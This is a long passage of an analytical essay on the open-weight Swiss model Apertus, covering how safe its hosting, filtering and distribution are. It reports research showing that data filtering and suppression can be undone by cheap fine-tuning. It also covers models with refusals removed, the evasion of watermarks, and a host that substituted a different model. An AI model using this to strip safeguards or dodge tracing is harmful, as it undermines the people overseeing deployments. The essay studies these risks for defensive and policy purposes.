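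Maiwald and colleagues then ran their own experiment on protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They trained models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins but about as well on others. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability almost completely. For language modelling in the largest model, this cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, which is mildly encouraging for developers of larger models.

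The best recent result comes from *DETER* (2026), an EPFL paper by Glarou and Martin Jaggi, one of the three leads of Apertus. They combined filtering with active suppression during the original training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. They then counted how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

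In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, suppression tripled the number of tokens needed compared with filtering alone. In the largest, with about 1 billion parameters, suppression multiplied the number by 20, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million. Unlearning after training multiplied it by only about 1.5. The model's general abilities suffered little, although its knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject, got somewhat worse.

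Glarou and Jaggi caution that even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training, and an attacker could process that many very quickly. They have not tested the method on a truly dangerous subject or on a model as large as the smaller Apertus. Because the method works during the original training, the Swiss team would probably have to train a new base model to get the full benefit.

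*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models (2026)* raises a theoretical objection to treating filtering as a guarantee: two models can contain equally little information about a dangerous dataset and still differ in how fast they would learn it. A developer who shows that the information is missing has not shown that it would be hard to put back. Casper and colleagues also describe a filtered model that could still answer questions about biological threats when given a document containing the answers. Filtering seems to work better on whole fields of science than on general tendencies such as offensive language.

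The dollar figures don't account for the suitable data and skill an attacker also needs. Fully open developers usually publish their filtered dataset and code, but they would first have to consider whether a precise record of what they removed could make that data easier to find. The need for data and skill may well stop an ordinary user acting alone. It is much less likely to stop a professional team, and if one team publishes its modified copy, others can use it without repeating the work. A safeguard on open weights therefore has to hold against the most capable person who wants to remove it, and none tested so far comes close to doing so.

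### The reply from marginal risk

Defenders of open release answer that releasing a dangerous model does not necessarily make the world more dangerous. They look at marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and books. Tse and colleagues accept this principle and say that a model adds very little risk if it only offers abilities that people can get cheaply elsewhere.

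For Apertus this is a good argument. The 70B scores slightly lower on the hazardous-knowledge questions than Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can already download. The 8B scores a little higher than the two models of similar size in the comparison, but a few points on a multiple-choice test are weak evidence of practical help. On child sexual abuse, Xu and colleagues found that Apertus with its refusals removed was no more compliant than the modified models of the same size already in circulation. Withholding Apertus would have been a large loss to its honest users and would barely have hindered an attacker.

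Open release also has security benefits to weigh against its risks. Security teams can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines to look for weaknesses, without showing their systems to an outside company. In *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, Ibrahim (2026) raises this possibility for Apertus and notes that criminals could exploit the same abilities. Both effects are probably small at present. If Apertus is too weak and unreliable to automate attacks, it is unlikely to be much better at automating defence.

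The benefit to researchers is easier to demonstrate. Along with version 1.5, the Apertus team launched Apertus Claritas, a public collection of studies of what happens inside the models. One group tried to detect invented facts from the 8B model's internal signals, which a host that returns only text would not provide. Their method worked on Llama but at first failed on Apertus. They found the signals grew about a hundredfold in the deeper layers, and after they corrected for this, the detector scored 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

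The marginal-risk argument is much weaker for a long series of releases, because each new model becomes part of what is "already available" when the next developer makes the comparison. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that is 5% more useful to attackers than the best one before it. Each increase looks negligible, but the last model is 63% more useful to attackers than the best model available at the start. Tse and colleagues make the same point without a numerical example, and want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release. They also say that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with what already exists, so claims of low marginal risk often have little evidence behind them.

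The marginal-risk argument also doesn't shift responsibility away from the release decision. Somebody has to compare the risks before the weights are published, because the copies can't be recalled if the comparison is wrong. A developer who judges models by marginal risk may publish more of them than one who judges by absolute risk, but both have to test before release.

Apertus's makers consider its coverage of languages and cultures its greatest strength relative to other models. For a speaker of a small language, the realistic alternative may be a much worse model or none, so Apertus could add more benefit and more harm there than in English. The manual review included one less well-resourced language, and safe behaviour was weakest in that language. The reviewers also checked whether the models could write propaganda in several such languages. Common free detectors still recognised the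 text as machine-made, but this is only partly reassuring because readers of propaganda rarely run it through a detector. A better test would compare Apertus with the best available alternative in each language where its makers claim an advantage, with the refusals removed from both models.

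## Commercial hosts, non-profit hosts and who pays for them

Even if a good host makes a model safer for its users, it may not need to be a non-profit. Companies already run open models for anyone who pays. They compete on price and speed, and they can buy the same filters as the Utility, which uses one from Amazon. On this view, a publicly funded host adds cost and bureaucracy to a service that already works, and does little for safety. Tan and colleagues list this among the objections to their own proposal.

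### What companies already provide

Companies were quick to host Apertus. Swisscom (2025), Switzerland's largest telecoms company, offered the first version to business customers from its release day. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let customers run it privately in a region of their choice, which Martin Jaggi welcomed as a way to make the team's work easily accessible to any organisation. The Swiss cloud company Infomaniak sells access to the new 70B, according to the web agency Liip. Proton, another Swiss company, has added Apertus 1.5 to its chat assistant Lumo, as Anchisi reports in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* (2026). Less than two months after the release, Xu and colleagues timed the 70B at five outside providers.

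Commercial hosts also do some of the maintenance that Tan and colleagues fear nobody will pay for. Infomaniak wanted a product to sell, but its work also helped the model's developers. Before the release of version 1.5, it contributed software that prepares images and sound for the model on graphics processors. The Apertus team reviewed the software and found that preparing several items in one batch changed the tokens the model received, so the software now handles each item separately.

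Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July with more than 200 signatories, makes the broader argument for the market. The signatories argue that open weights create competition among cloud services as well as developers, which lowers prices and lets customers change supplier. They concede that nobody controls weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think having many people examine open models is safer than relying on a few closed ones. They want governments to widen access to computing for startups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, but they do not ask for public hosts.

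Several of the signatories, including Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq and Nebius, sell hosting, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. They offer no measurements of how safely they run other people's models. Mozilla, which funds the Utility, and Amazon, which gives it computing power, also signed, so both evidently don't oppose commercial hosting.

### Models with too few customers

A commercial host usually charges by the token and shares each machine among many customers, which makes a popular model cheap to use. If a model has few users, the machine is idle most of the time, so the host has little reason to offer the model.

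*Running open LLM models* describes how the British charity mySociety, which builds online tools for citizens, tried in 2025 to use the 7B version of Ai2's OLMo 2 to judge whether Wikipedia links suited particular sentences in parliamentary debates. No inference service offered the model directly, so mySociety rented a private server through Hugging Face for about $0.80 an hour. A server for the 13B version cost about $2 an hour. The server could switch itself off when idle, but then took a few minutes to start again.

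Running the smaller model for an hour a day would cost about $24 a month, which mySociety found reasonable for work it could do in batches. A public chatbot has to answer at any time, and running the same server around the clock would cost about $580 a month. So the lack of a ready service was a nuisance for mySociety, but it could be an obstacle for a small deployer such as the tenants' association in Geneva.

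The Utility might not have filled this gap. Public AI favours models with government support, and the model builders it names in *About us* are Swiss, Singaporean, Swedish and Spanish institutions. Ai2 is not among them. The case for a subsidised host is probably strongest for a new national model in a small language, which may have many potential users but few business customers.

Tan and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that a company can change its terms or stop offering a model, as Alibaba did in April 2026 when it ended free access to Qwen Code, its programming assistant. They also point out that Meta can revoke its licence for Llama. Neither risk is very worrying for Apertus, because its Apache licence is irrevocable and another host can run the same weights if one drops the model. A non-profit that depends on donated machines can also lose them at short notice.

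They add that public AI should underwrite commercial hosting, not replace it. But their examples are mostly about building models, such as BLOOM and the image models that the non-profit LAION trained using a German public supercomputer. These show that public computing can produce good open models, but not whether the public should also pay to host them.

### Whether a host serves the model it advertises

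A developer's safety tests are of little use to a deployer whose host is secretly running a different model. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, found an inexpensive way to check. Each language model tends to give certain answers to requests such as "Name a smell" or "Name a villain", and these tendencies differ enough between models to identify them. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer to 96 such questions. Parikh then put the same questions to hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to competing providers, and calculated which of the 94 models was most likely to have produced each host's answers.

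In the audit, 92 of 96 offers of 13 open models matched the model advertised. This is a good result for the market, given that prices for a single model differed by up to thirtyfold.

One host, however, was selling Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The model called itself Gemma in two out of three answers, and the billed token counts matched Gemma's exactly. On the day of the audit, four out of ten ordinary requests for Maverick went to this host. Parikh, an outsider who had found the problem, reported it to the host and OpenRouter on 14 October 2026. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but OpenRouter reproduced the suspicious token counts the next day and had taken down the listing by 20 October.

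Of the other three mismatches, one was probably the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remain unexplained. Smaller differences were more common. In all, 22 of the 96 offers gave measurably different answers from other hosts of the same model. Different settings explain some of this. Eleven of the 15 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash had it reason before nearly every answer, while three never did. Some hosts also bill for more text than the customer sent, so they appear to add hidden instructions.

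None of this shows that a non-profit would be more reliable. The audit did not cover any of the public-interest models, and one of the two unexplained cases involved a model hosted by Mistral, the company that made it. The published comparison for Apertus measures speed. Xu and colleagues found that the wait for the first token ranged from 82 to 470 milliseconds, but they made only one run and could not determine whether some providers give worse answers.

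Parikh's method could fill part of that gap. It needs only ordinary chat replies, unlike most of the Apertus team's own tests, and the whole audit cost $7.20. The Apertus developers could publish a profile of their model's answers, and any deployer could then check a host against it for a few cents. The check would reveal a substituted model but not a weak filter, and a dishonest host could learn to recognise the published questions and send them to the real model. Still, regular checks on every host would probably help users of open models more than one additional honest host would.

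### Filters and logs

Commercial hosts can filter and monitor as well as a non-profit can, but some advertise that they do not. According to *Apertus 70B*, its sales page for the model, the European gateway Opper logs nothing, keeps nothing for abuse monitoring and runs no classifier to flag forbidden requests. The Utility filters requests and keeps technical logs for up to 90 days, so if both follow their stated policies, it does much more to prevent misuse.

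Opper has a sound commercial reason for its policy. A law firm that wants to summarise confidential documents will prefer a host that keeps no record of them, and it can add its own filter if it needs one. But the same policy also suits a customer who wants to misuse the model. Someone the Utility refuses doesn't have to download the weights, because a company will run an unfiltered Apertus for a fee.

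A host's policy on privacy and filtering seems to depend more on its customers than on whether it is a company or a non-profit. The Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, a public body, promises researchers in its *LLM Inference API Service* that it does not record their prompts or the model's responses. Metagov's Inference Cooperative offers enclaves that the host cannot read. Businesses and researchers ask for privacy, and they usually have accounts that make them traceable. The host of a free chat page open to strangers has more reason to filter. Governments that wanted every host to filter would have to require it of all of them, and people with private copies of a model could still ignore the rule.

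### Who pays for the Utility

Donors provide the Utility's machines. In its first week it had six computing partners in five countries, including Amazon, the cloud companies Exoscale and Cudo, AI Singapore and CSCS. In October 2026, Public AI still listed all of these on its home page, along with Australia's national computing centre. That suggests a stable group of supporters, but the page also still presented the first Apertus release as news, so the list may be out of date.

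Donated machines are worth a lot to a small organisation. At the rate of use Public AI planned for the launch, the Amazon credits for Zurich alone would be worth about half a million dollars a year, though actual use was lower. Public AI still tells potential donors that its "pilot" will show what public AI can do "outside the orbit of big tech". That claim is hard to reconcile with a service that runs partly on Amazon's servers and uses Amazon's filter.

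Metagov, an established non-profit, is the project's fiscal sponsor. It receives and administers grants for the project, which has not set itself up as a charity. The grants come from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute (which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI) and the Center for Cultural Innovation (a Californian arts funder). Public AI names these funders but does not say how much they give or for how long. Fiscal sponsorship is a cheap and quick way to start, but it leaves the service dependent on further grants.

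Sanders and Schneier report that the Utility will explore advertising, usage charges and premium subscriptions. Advertising would conflict with the case for public AI, because a host that sells ads earns more when people spend longer on the site and reveal more about themselves. Charging developers for usage is less troubling, but it would make the Utility compete with Infomaniak and others on price. Subscriptions for heavy users could pay for free service for everyone else. In July 2026 the public could still use the 70B model with a free account and the 8B model without one, so Public AI had not yet had to charge ordinary users.

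CSCS instead covers the cost by deducting researchers' use of the model from the computing time they already receive for each project. This makes the cost visible, requires no separate fundraising, and gives researchers a reason not to waste computing. But a service for Swiss researchers could not replace a host for the general public.

### The Swiss cooperative and Current AI

Two newer organisations might provide steadier support. One is the Swiss Public Inference Utility, a cooperative founded to work with the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus. Sanders and Schneier mention it in February 2026 as part of the team's effort to make the project last, but give no details of its members, money or rules. The project's home page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, does not mention it and lists only Swisscom as a strategic partner. The cooperative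 is therefore unproven as a source of support, but its legal form is promising. Each member of a Swiss cooperative has one vote, so if users and deployers could join, they would have a say that users of the Utility currently lack.

Current AI is a non-profit that began at the AI summit in Paris in early 2025 with €100 million from the French government. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce have also contributed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, puts total commitments at more than $400 million and the target at $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, who used to run Mozilla's AI strategy, describes the backers as funders, not investors, meaning they do not expect a financial return.

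A tenth of one percent of those commitments, $400,000, would pay for nearly ten months of computing in Zurich at the planned rate. Money on that scale could easily keep the Utility running and pay for safety staff. But Current AI had only just started spending in July 2026, it has many other aims, and it is not among the funders that Public AI names. The closest link between them is Joshua Tan, who leads work on the Utility and lists Current AI as one of his affiliations in the position paper. That link may make support more likely, but it also gives the main advocate of publicly funded hosting ties to both a host and a potential funder, which is a reason to want outside evidence that the money does some good.

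### To whom the host and the developer answer

A commercial host answers to its shareholders and, through contracts, to its customers, and it loses revenue when a dissatisfied customer leaves. Public AI loses no income when users leave the Utility, and even saves some computing. Only its grant-makers, the companies that lend it machines, and Metagov can put real pressure on it, and they are unlikely to notice if the model gives a user in Manila bad medical advice.

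Public funding does not guarantee public oversight, as the Apertus project shows. Civil servants at Swiss public institutions lead the project and intend its model for wide use in public administration, but it lacks the oversight that a public utility would have. Sanders and Schneier argue that a full version of public AI would combine public money with political oversight.

The scientists want to stay independent of government because taking political input would complicate their work and because they do not want to give up authority over their project. The first reason is a practical worry for a small team with a lot to do. The second is less persuasive, since most public officials would probably also like more authority over their own work. A better argument for independence is that a government that could direct the training of a widely used chatbot might be tempted to change what the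 chatbot tells people about the government.

The team did make some effort to consult the public. They based the model's eleven-article charter on what they see as Swiss civic traditions, such as direct democracy and privacy protection, then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents and found average agreement of 97% with its principles. They took this as evidence that the charter broadly represents Swiss public interests.

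A larger survey would not have made this much more convincing. Most people will agree with privacy and personal autonomy when asked about each one separately. That general approval is little guide to how they would make the difficult choices, which arise when two principles conflict, for example when someone wants information that could hurt another person. The residents were also reacting to a finished draft that they had no power to change. Public AI is the official international host of Apertus, so many of the people who use the model there had no chance to be consulted.

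It is also uncertain how closely the model follows the charter. For the first version, the team trained Apertus on controversial questions and had another model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, score its answers against the charter. For version 1.5, the team used the special charter training stage only for the 8B model and released the 70B model without it. Xu and colleagues point out that anyone who disagrees with a principle can see what to change and retrain the model. This is an advantage of publishing the values, but only for people with the skill and computers to retrain a model. The team has said it intends to set up a more democratic process for revising the charter.

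Public AI describes its ambition as "a BBC for AI", and the BBC is an example of a middle way between political control and none. British ministers do not decide what it broadcasts, but it works under a time-limited public charter, and viewers who are unhappy with its answer to a complaint can usually go to an outside regulator. A similar arrangement for Apertus and its hosts could leave technical decisions to the scientists while giving users somewhere to appeal. It would also give the Utility a published procedure for complaints about dangerous answers, which it currently lacks.

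### Inefficiency and capture

Critics of public technology projects doubt that better governance would be enough. Governments have often wasted money on computer systems, they struggle to hire good engineers, and organised interests can steer public bodies to serve themselves, which economists call capture. Tan and colleagues accept that the concern is valid, but reply that public institutions also produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. They note that governments already spend a lot on AI, much of it on companies' products, and propose redirecting that money instead of taking it from other public services. They add that public AI need not be run by a government department, since funders could support existing non-profits.

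These examples show that public bodies can build difficult technology. They are weaker evidence that a public body can run a dependable public service every day at a reasonable cost. Even Hubble went into orbit with a faulty mirror, which astronauts corrected three years later. A national library or a weather service might be a fairer comparison, because both have to serve people continuously and stay up to date.

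Tan and colleagues also give the critics some support, acknowledging that European countries divided public computing among so many separate language models that no project had enough to reach the frontier. The largest current effort, OpenEuroLLM, brings together 20 institutions and has more than 10 million hours of processor time, but Tan and colleagues call the quality of its models so far "unremarkable". Hosting could become similarly fragmented if each country insisted on its own service. The Utility's design is sensible in this respect because it puts several countries' models and machines behind one website.

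They name the European Research Council, the physics laboratory CERN and the web standards body W3C as institutions that resist capture. Many governments or organisations pay for each of these, so no single funder can easily dictate terms. The Utility partly meets that standard, since it has several donors in different countries, but Amazon supplies servers, filtering and engineers' time. If Amazon left, Public AI would have to replace part of its safety system as well as its computing.

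Tan and colleagues observe that Meta and other companies that release open models would benefit from publicly funded inference, because cheaper inference makes the products built on it more profitable. A government that funds inference to help citizens could therefore end up paying part of the running costs of profitable companies, which is a subtler form of capture. Public AI limits this risk by concentrating on public models, and a funder could limit it further by paying for work that companies have little reason to do, such as keeping old versions online for auditors, checking other hosts for substituted models, and employing people to read complaints in languages with few paying customers.

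## How much use a host can see and correct

A host can filter, log or correct only the requests that reach it. The safety a funder gets for its money therefore depends on how much of a model's use, especially its harmful use, passes through a host willing to act. Nobody appears to have published the share for Apertus, either for all use or for harmful use. The available figures count downloads, known deployments and altered copies, which give only a rough idea of these shares.

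### Why four million downloads are not four million users

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus from Hugging Face more than four million times, according to *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Oleg Lavrovsky, the project's community lead, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivative versions, the article also reports. The best count of hosted users is Public AI's figure of 15,000 for the Utility's first week, more than a year ago.

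Dividing the number of hosted users by the number of downloads would give a meaningless figure, because downloads count file transfers rather than users. A company's test server that fetches the model every night adds 365 downloads a year but no users. A host may fetch the weights a few times and then serve thousands of people. Many people probably download a model, try it once and delete it. Hugging Face's count also leaves out copies that colleagues share or that people get from Ollama.

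Martin Jaggi told the Swiss IT company ti&m that the model's developers "cannot track its use completely". He named some users, including the Canton of Ticino, the University of Göttingen, and the Federal Supreme Court in Lausanne, which was running a pilot. Public bodies with sensitive documents have good reason to keep the model on their own machines. According to Ibrahim, Ticino's migration office benefits most because it handles personal documents in many languages. A mistranslation there could do more damage than a bad answer on a public chat page, and the Utility would never see it. But the canton can check and correct its own system, so use that bypasses a public host may still be supervised.

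Developers may learn very little even from hosted use of their models. The Utility had been hosting the researchers' models for a year when Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant in September 2026, yet Anchisi wrote that the addition gave the researchers direct feedback from real-world use "for the first time".

Tokens would be a better measure of use than downloads. Hosts that charge by the token already count them, and monthly totals from every host would show how much hosted use there is and how much of it goes through a filter, though they would still leave out self-hosted use.

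### Private copies and altered copies

*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) is a study of r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run and adapt open models on their own machines. The forum's members value reliability, privacy and the chance to experiment, and some want to get around restrictions they regard as censorship. They are enthusiasts, so the study can't show how common each motive is among everyone who runs a private copy. It does suggest that a filtering host doesn't receive a random sample of requests, because people who expect a refusal have a reason to go elsewhere.

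Many of them can use a model whose refusals someone else has already removed, usually called an "uncensored" model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or less than 2%. The number of new ones grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, some 45 times the figure for Apertus. A few popular models raise the average, as the tenth most downloaded had 2.6 million downloads. These figures also count downloads rather than users, so the same problems apply.

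A newer study, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), looked at how these models spread. The researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and checked everything 15 prolific producers had published. They then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates, which left 12,360 repositories (the pages where people download files). Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models and 8,164 held compressed copies. The rest were 547 merges, which combine the weights of several models, and 178 malicious datasets.

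That is more than two compressed copies for every original, so removing an original from the site would leave most of the models derived from it in place. The researchers also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that build in an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. Someone who installs such a program doesn't need to know how to remove a safeguard, or even that anyone has removed it.

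The two studies searched and counted differently, so their similar totals don't mean that growth has stopped. Both probably missed altered models with innocuous names. The totals also don't measure harm, since a novelist or security researcher tired of needless refusals might reasonably prefer such a model. But they do show that a person refused by a host can easily find an alternative.

### From the share of use to the harm prevented

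A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

harm prevented = share of harmful use that passes through the host × share of that use the filter catches

As an invented example, suppose 60% of accidental harm comes from conversations that pass through the host, and the host's filter catches 90% of the harm in those conversations. The host then prevents 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all accidental harm. Suppose also that most people who deliberately misuse the model have moved to unfiltered copies, so only 10% of deliberate misuse still passes through the host. The same filter then prevents 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all deliberate misuse.

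If 10% of misuse passes through the host, improving its filter to catch 99% of that misuse instead of 90% would raise the share of all misuse prevented from 9% to only 9.9%. Doubling the share that passes through the host to 20% would prevent 18% of all misuse with the 90% filter, but a host has few ways to attract people who want to avoid it.

Both results are probably too high. A filter for abuse and prohibited topics is unlikely to catch a wrong drug dose, because the answer looks much like a correct one. If the filter caught only 30% of accidental harm, the host would prevent 18% of it, and most of the remaining benefit would have to come from people reporting errors and the host correcting them. For misuse, the formula counts every blocked request as a harm prevented. If half of the blocked users then succeed with a private copy, the 9% falls to 4.5%. This is less of a problem for accidental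 harm, because the user never wanted the harmful answer.

The first share should also include only hosts that filter. A customer who misuses Apertus through an unfiltered host such as Opper should be counted with the self-hosters.

OpenAI (2024) reported an early example of a company catching attackers because they used its service. In a March 2024 response to the US government's request for comments on open weights, it said it had recently worked with Microsoft to disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that had been using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that it could not have done this if the weights had been widely available, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without using its service.

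The argument is sound, although OpenAI had a commercial interest in keeping its best models closed. The hackers presumably accepted the risk of being watched because they wanted models they could not run privately. A host of Apertus has no such advantage, because anyone can download its weights, or those of stronger models, for free. Even the invented 10% may be too high for skilled attackers. Careless or impulsive misusers are more likely to stay with whatever service is easiest to use, so a host's filter has a better chance of stopping them.

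### How a correction reaches a copy

A host can replace a faulty model once for all its users, but the owner of a private copy has to hear about the new version, decide it is worth having, download it, test it with other software and start using it. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, one uncorrected flaw can cause failures in all of them.

Some owners have good reasons to delay moving to version 1.5. Xu and colleagues found that version 1.5 of the 70B Apertus invented answers to 59.6% of short factual questions, up from 54.0% for version 1.0. Both model sizes also did worse than in version 1.0 on XNLI, which tests in several languages whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. At release, version 1.5 needed the developers' own modified copies of standard serving software. Xu and colleagues consider fixed and documented behaviour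 a benefit for public administrations, so an office that has thoroughly tested version 1.0 may be right to keep it for a while.

A host that can distribute a correction quickly can also distribute a new fault quickly. Version 1.5 sometimes misidentifies the organisation that created it, particularly in languages with less training data. Version 1.0 did not have this fault. Everyone whose host switched to version 1.5 on the day of its release was immediately exposed to it.

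Old versions will probably stay in use for a long time. While version 1.5 was still in preparation, Jaggi told ti&m that there had been 2.5 million downloads, so well over half of the four million downloads were of the first generation. Hack Apertus, a series of programming contests that began in October 2026, still lists a first-generation 8B model alongside the new ones.

Modified versions take longer still to correct. AI Singapore trained its version from the first Apertus. A correction in Apertus 1.5 would reach users of that version only if AI Singapore repeated its training on the new weights, sites such as Ollama offered the result, and deployers installed it. To take another invented figure, if half of the copies were updated at each step, only one user in eight would get the correction.

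Unlike an anonymous download, the gated download gives the developers an email list, which helps with the first difficulty, that of users hearing about a new version. If reviewers found that the model gave dangerous medical advice in Serbian, the developers could write to everyone on the list the same day.

But the list shows who clicked "Agree", not who is running the model now. A consultant may have downloaded it once for ten clients, and an employee who signed up may have left. People who get the model elsewhere are not on the list. One such source is *apertus v1.5 8b text*, a text-only conversion of the new 8B on Hugging Face. It works with ordinary software, while the original needs modified copies of that software, so it appeals to people who don't want to process images or sound. Its publisher responsibly copied the developers' gate, with automatic approval. But anyone who agrees there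 shares their contact details with that publisher, who would have to pass on any warning from the Swiss team.

### Deletion requests and the missing filter

Personal data is hard to correct through this update system, because the person who wants a correction usually has no connection with the people running the model. If someone discovers that Apertus gives out their home address and asks the developers to delete it, the developers have to get that deletion to every copy of the model.

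For the first version, the developers planned to do this with an output filter. In the original use policy, the joint AI institute of ETH Zurich and EPFL promised a regularly updated file of hash values. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, but the text is hard to recover from the code. A deployer's software would calculate hashes for pieces of each answer, compare them with the file and remove any piece that matched. The developers could then distribute a list of what to delete without publishing the names and addresses on it.

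Swiss AI advised deployers to download the filter every six months, but it had not supplied one by the time version 1.5 came out.

A working filter would still have had weaknesses. Hashing normally finds only exact matches, so a filter that blocks "Müller" could miss "Mueller" unless the software first converts both to one spelling. Because names and telephone numbers are easy to guess, anyone could also hash a whole telephone directory and compare the results with the file to find out who had asked for deletion. Deployers could also leave the filter out.

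With version 1.5, swiss-ai stopped promising a filter, and the developers now rely on their planned twice-yearly releases of new weights. Deployers can't leave out a correction that is built into the weights, but such corrections arrive slowly. The first two versions came out almost eleven months apart, so a person who asked for deletion just after the first release could have waited nearly that long for new weights.

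It is also unclear how much removed information the new version retains. The developers made version 1.5 by continuing to train version 1.0, so removing an address from the later training data doesn't necessarily erase what the model learned from the earlier data. The team did reduce this risk from the beginning by removing personal details from the data and using a training method that limits word-for-word memorisation. The surest remedy would be to train a model from scratch on the corrected data. Jaggi told ti&m to expect a completely new foundation model towards the end of the year, but Ibrahim reports that the project's roadmap puts Apertus 2.0 in 2027.

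### Watermarks and fingerprints

A developer who can't see how people use a model can still try to recognise the model or its output. One method is to watermark the text. The software running the model makes certain words slightly more likely, following a secret pattern, and a detector set up with that pattern can later recognise the text. This could show, for instance, that many fake product reviews came from one model. But Casper and colleagues note that these watermarks depend on special software, which anyone running the model can switch off. Even if a host watermarked everything it served, text from private copies would be unmarked.

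A developer can instead put the watermark in the weights. It might train the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights. Asking the secret question can reveal which model a website is using, but checking for the noise pattern requires the model file. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary changes such as compression, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks for tracing content undetectable. Some watermarks in the weights resist removal quite well, but they can still fail after a combination of changes or after distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers.

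Fully open developers have a further difficulty, because publishing how a watermark was made would make it much easier to remove. The Apertus team, which publishes its training data and code, would have to keep that part of the training secret and so make an exception to its principle of full openness.

Fingerprinting needs no secret because it relies on features a model already has. The weights of a fine-tuned copy usually remain statistically related to those of its parent, whereas the weights of separately trained models do not show this relationship. Researchers have used it to reconstruct family trees of models from the weights alone. Casper and colleagues say that comparing two models takes little computation, but that mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

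The Apertus team would have a much easier job, since it needs to compare each new upload only with its own models. Apertus has an unusual internal design, so the team could narrow the search further by reading the configuration files that often accompany models on Hugging Face. People who modify the models can still obscure the relationship by merging, which mixes the weights of several parent models, or by distillation, which passes on behaviour but no weights.

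A tester who has only a chat window has to rely on the model's answers, as Parikh did in the audit of commercial hosts. Further training can change those answers too. Asking the model who made it is unreliable, as the confusion in version 1.5 shows.

Even a perfect fingerprint would show only that a model descends from Apertus, not what someone is doing with a copy on a private computer. Few developers seem to be working on these methods. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open models of 2025 and found no mention of watermarks or fingerprints.

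### Watching repositories and sharing warnings

Most people still get their models from a few places. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) argues that running models locally reduces dependence on large cloud companies but gives new power to those who coordinate releases and to the sites and programs through which users download and load models. The paper treats this mainly as a competition problem, but it is also an opportunity to improve safety, because a warning on Hugging Face or in a popular program for running models could reach many people whom no host serves.

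Repository monitoring can find public copies that advertise missing safeguards, and a site can then label or remove them. In the study of criminal use, Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the uncensored models as violating its content policy, labelling them as not for all audiences. An uploader can avoid a keyword search by choosing a neutral name, and can repost a compressed copy after the site removes the original. Fingerprinting would catch some of these copies, but it needs more computing than a keyword search. Repository monitoring cannot find copies that people send privately.

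Programs that run models locally could also check each model a user loads against a public list of faulty versions and show a warning if it is listed, much as a web browser warns about a dangerous site. The program could download the list and do the check on the user's machine, so nobody else would learn which model the user was running. Users could switch the warnings off, but those who mean no harm would have little reason to.

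Such a list would include only faults that people notice and report. Whoever reports a fault would have to identify the affected version and describe the problem, and someone would have to publish a correction. Software companies have long exchanged warnings about security holes in this way. Deployers can learn from a warning what is wrong with a model, which they can't learn from a watermark or a fingerprint.

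This system also works less well for modified models, because an altered copy has a different name and file hash. The compression fault that OnPrem.ai found in the 8B Apertus matters to anyone who publishes or downloads a compressed copy, but a warning listed under the original model's name might not reach them. Publishers of modified models would need to record which model they started from and how they changed it. When they don't, fingerprinting could sometimes identify the original model.

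A public warning can also help attackers, which is why security researchers often keep a flaw secret until the people who can fix it have had time to. OpenAI's 2024 comment recommended something similar for dangerous new abilities, with early notice to the operators of critical infrastructure. The developers of an open model would have to know whom to tell first. For Apertus, they could start with the operators of the 70 deployments that Lavrovsky knows about. The email list from the gated download is much broader, but anyone can join it, including people who would exploit the fault.

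## What feedback from users and deployers can reveal

Companies that run their own chatbots learn of many faults from their users. Tan and colleagues argue that open models are at a disadvantage because this evidence stays with separate hosts. In one well-documented case, complaints from Apertus users led its developers to change how they test the model. An agreement with Proton, in place since September 2026, could bring the developers far more feedback.

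### From a bad answer to a corrected model

Suppose the tenants' association's chatbot tells a member in Geneva that she has 60 days to contest a rent increase, when Swiss law gives her 30. She may not notice the mistake until she has missed the deadline. She then has to tell the association, which has to work out whether it is at fault.

What looks like a fault in Apertus may come from the chatbot's standing instructions, which the association wrote and can quickly edit. Such instructions can change a model's answers a great deal. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) reports a test in which one model answered the same 50 short dilemmas about streets and public space under different instructions. The model had to favour cars, favour walking, cycling and public transport, or propose a compromise. It compromised in 24% of cases with instructions from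 a single author, and in about half with instructions from a collection that community groups had helped write.

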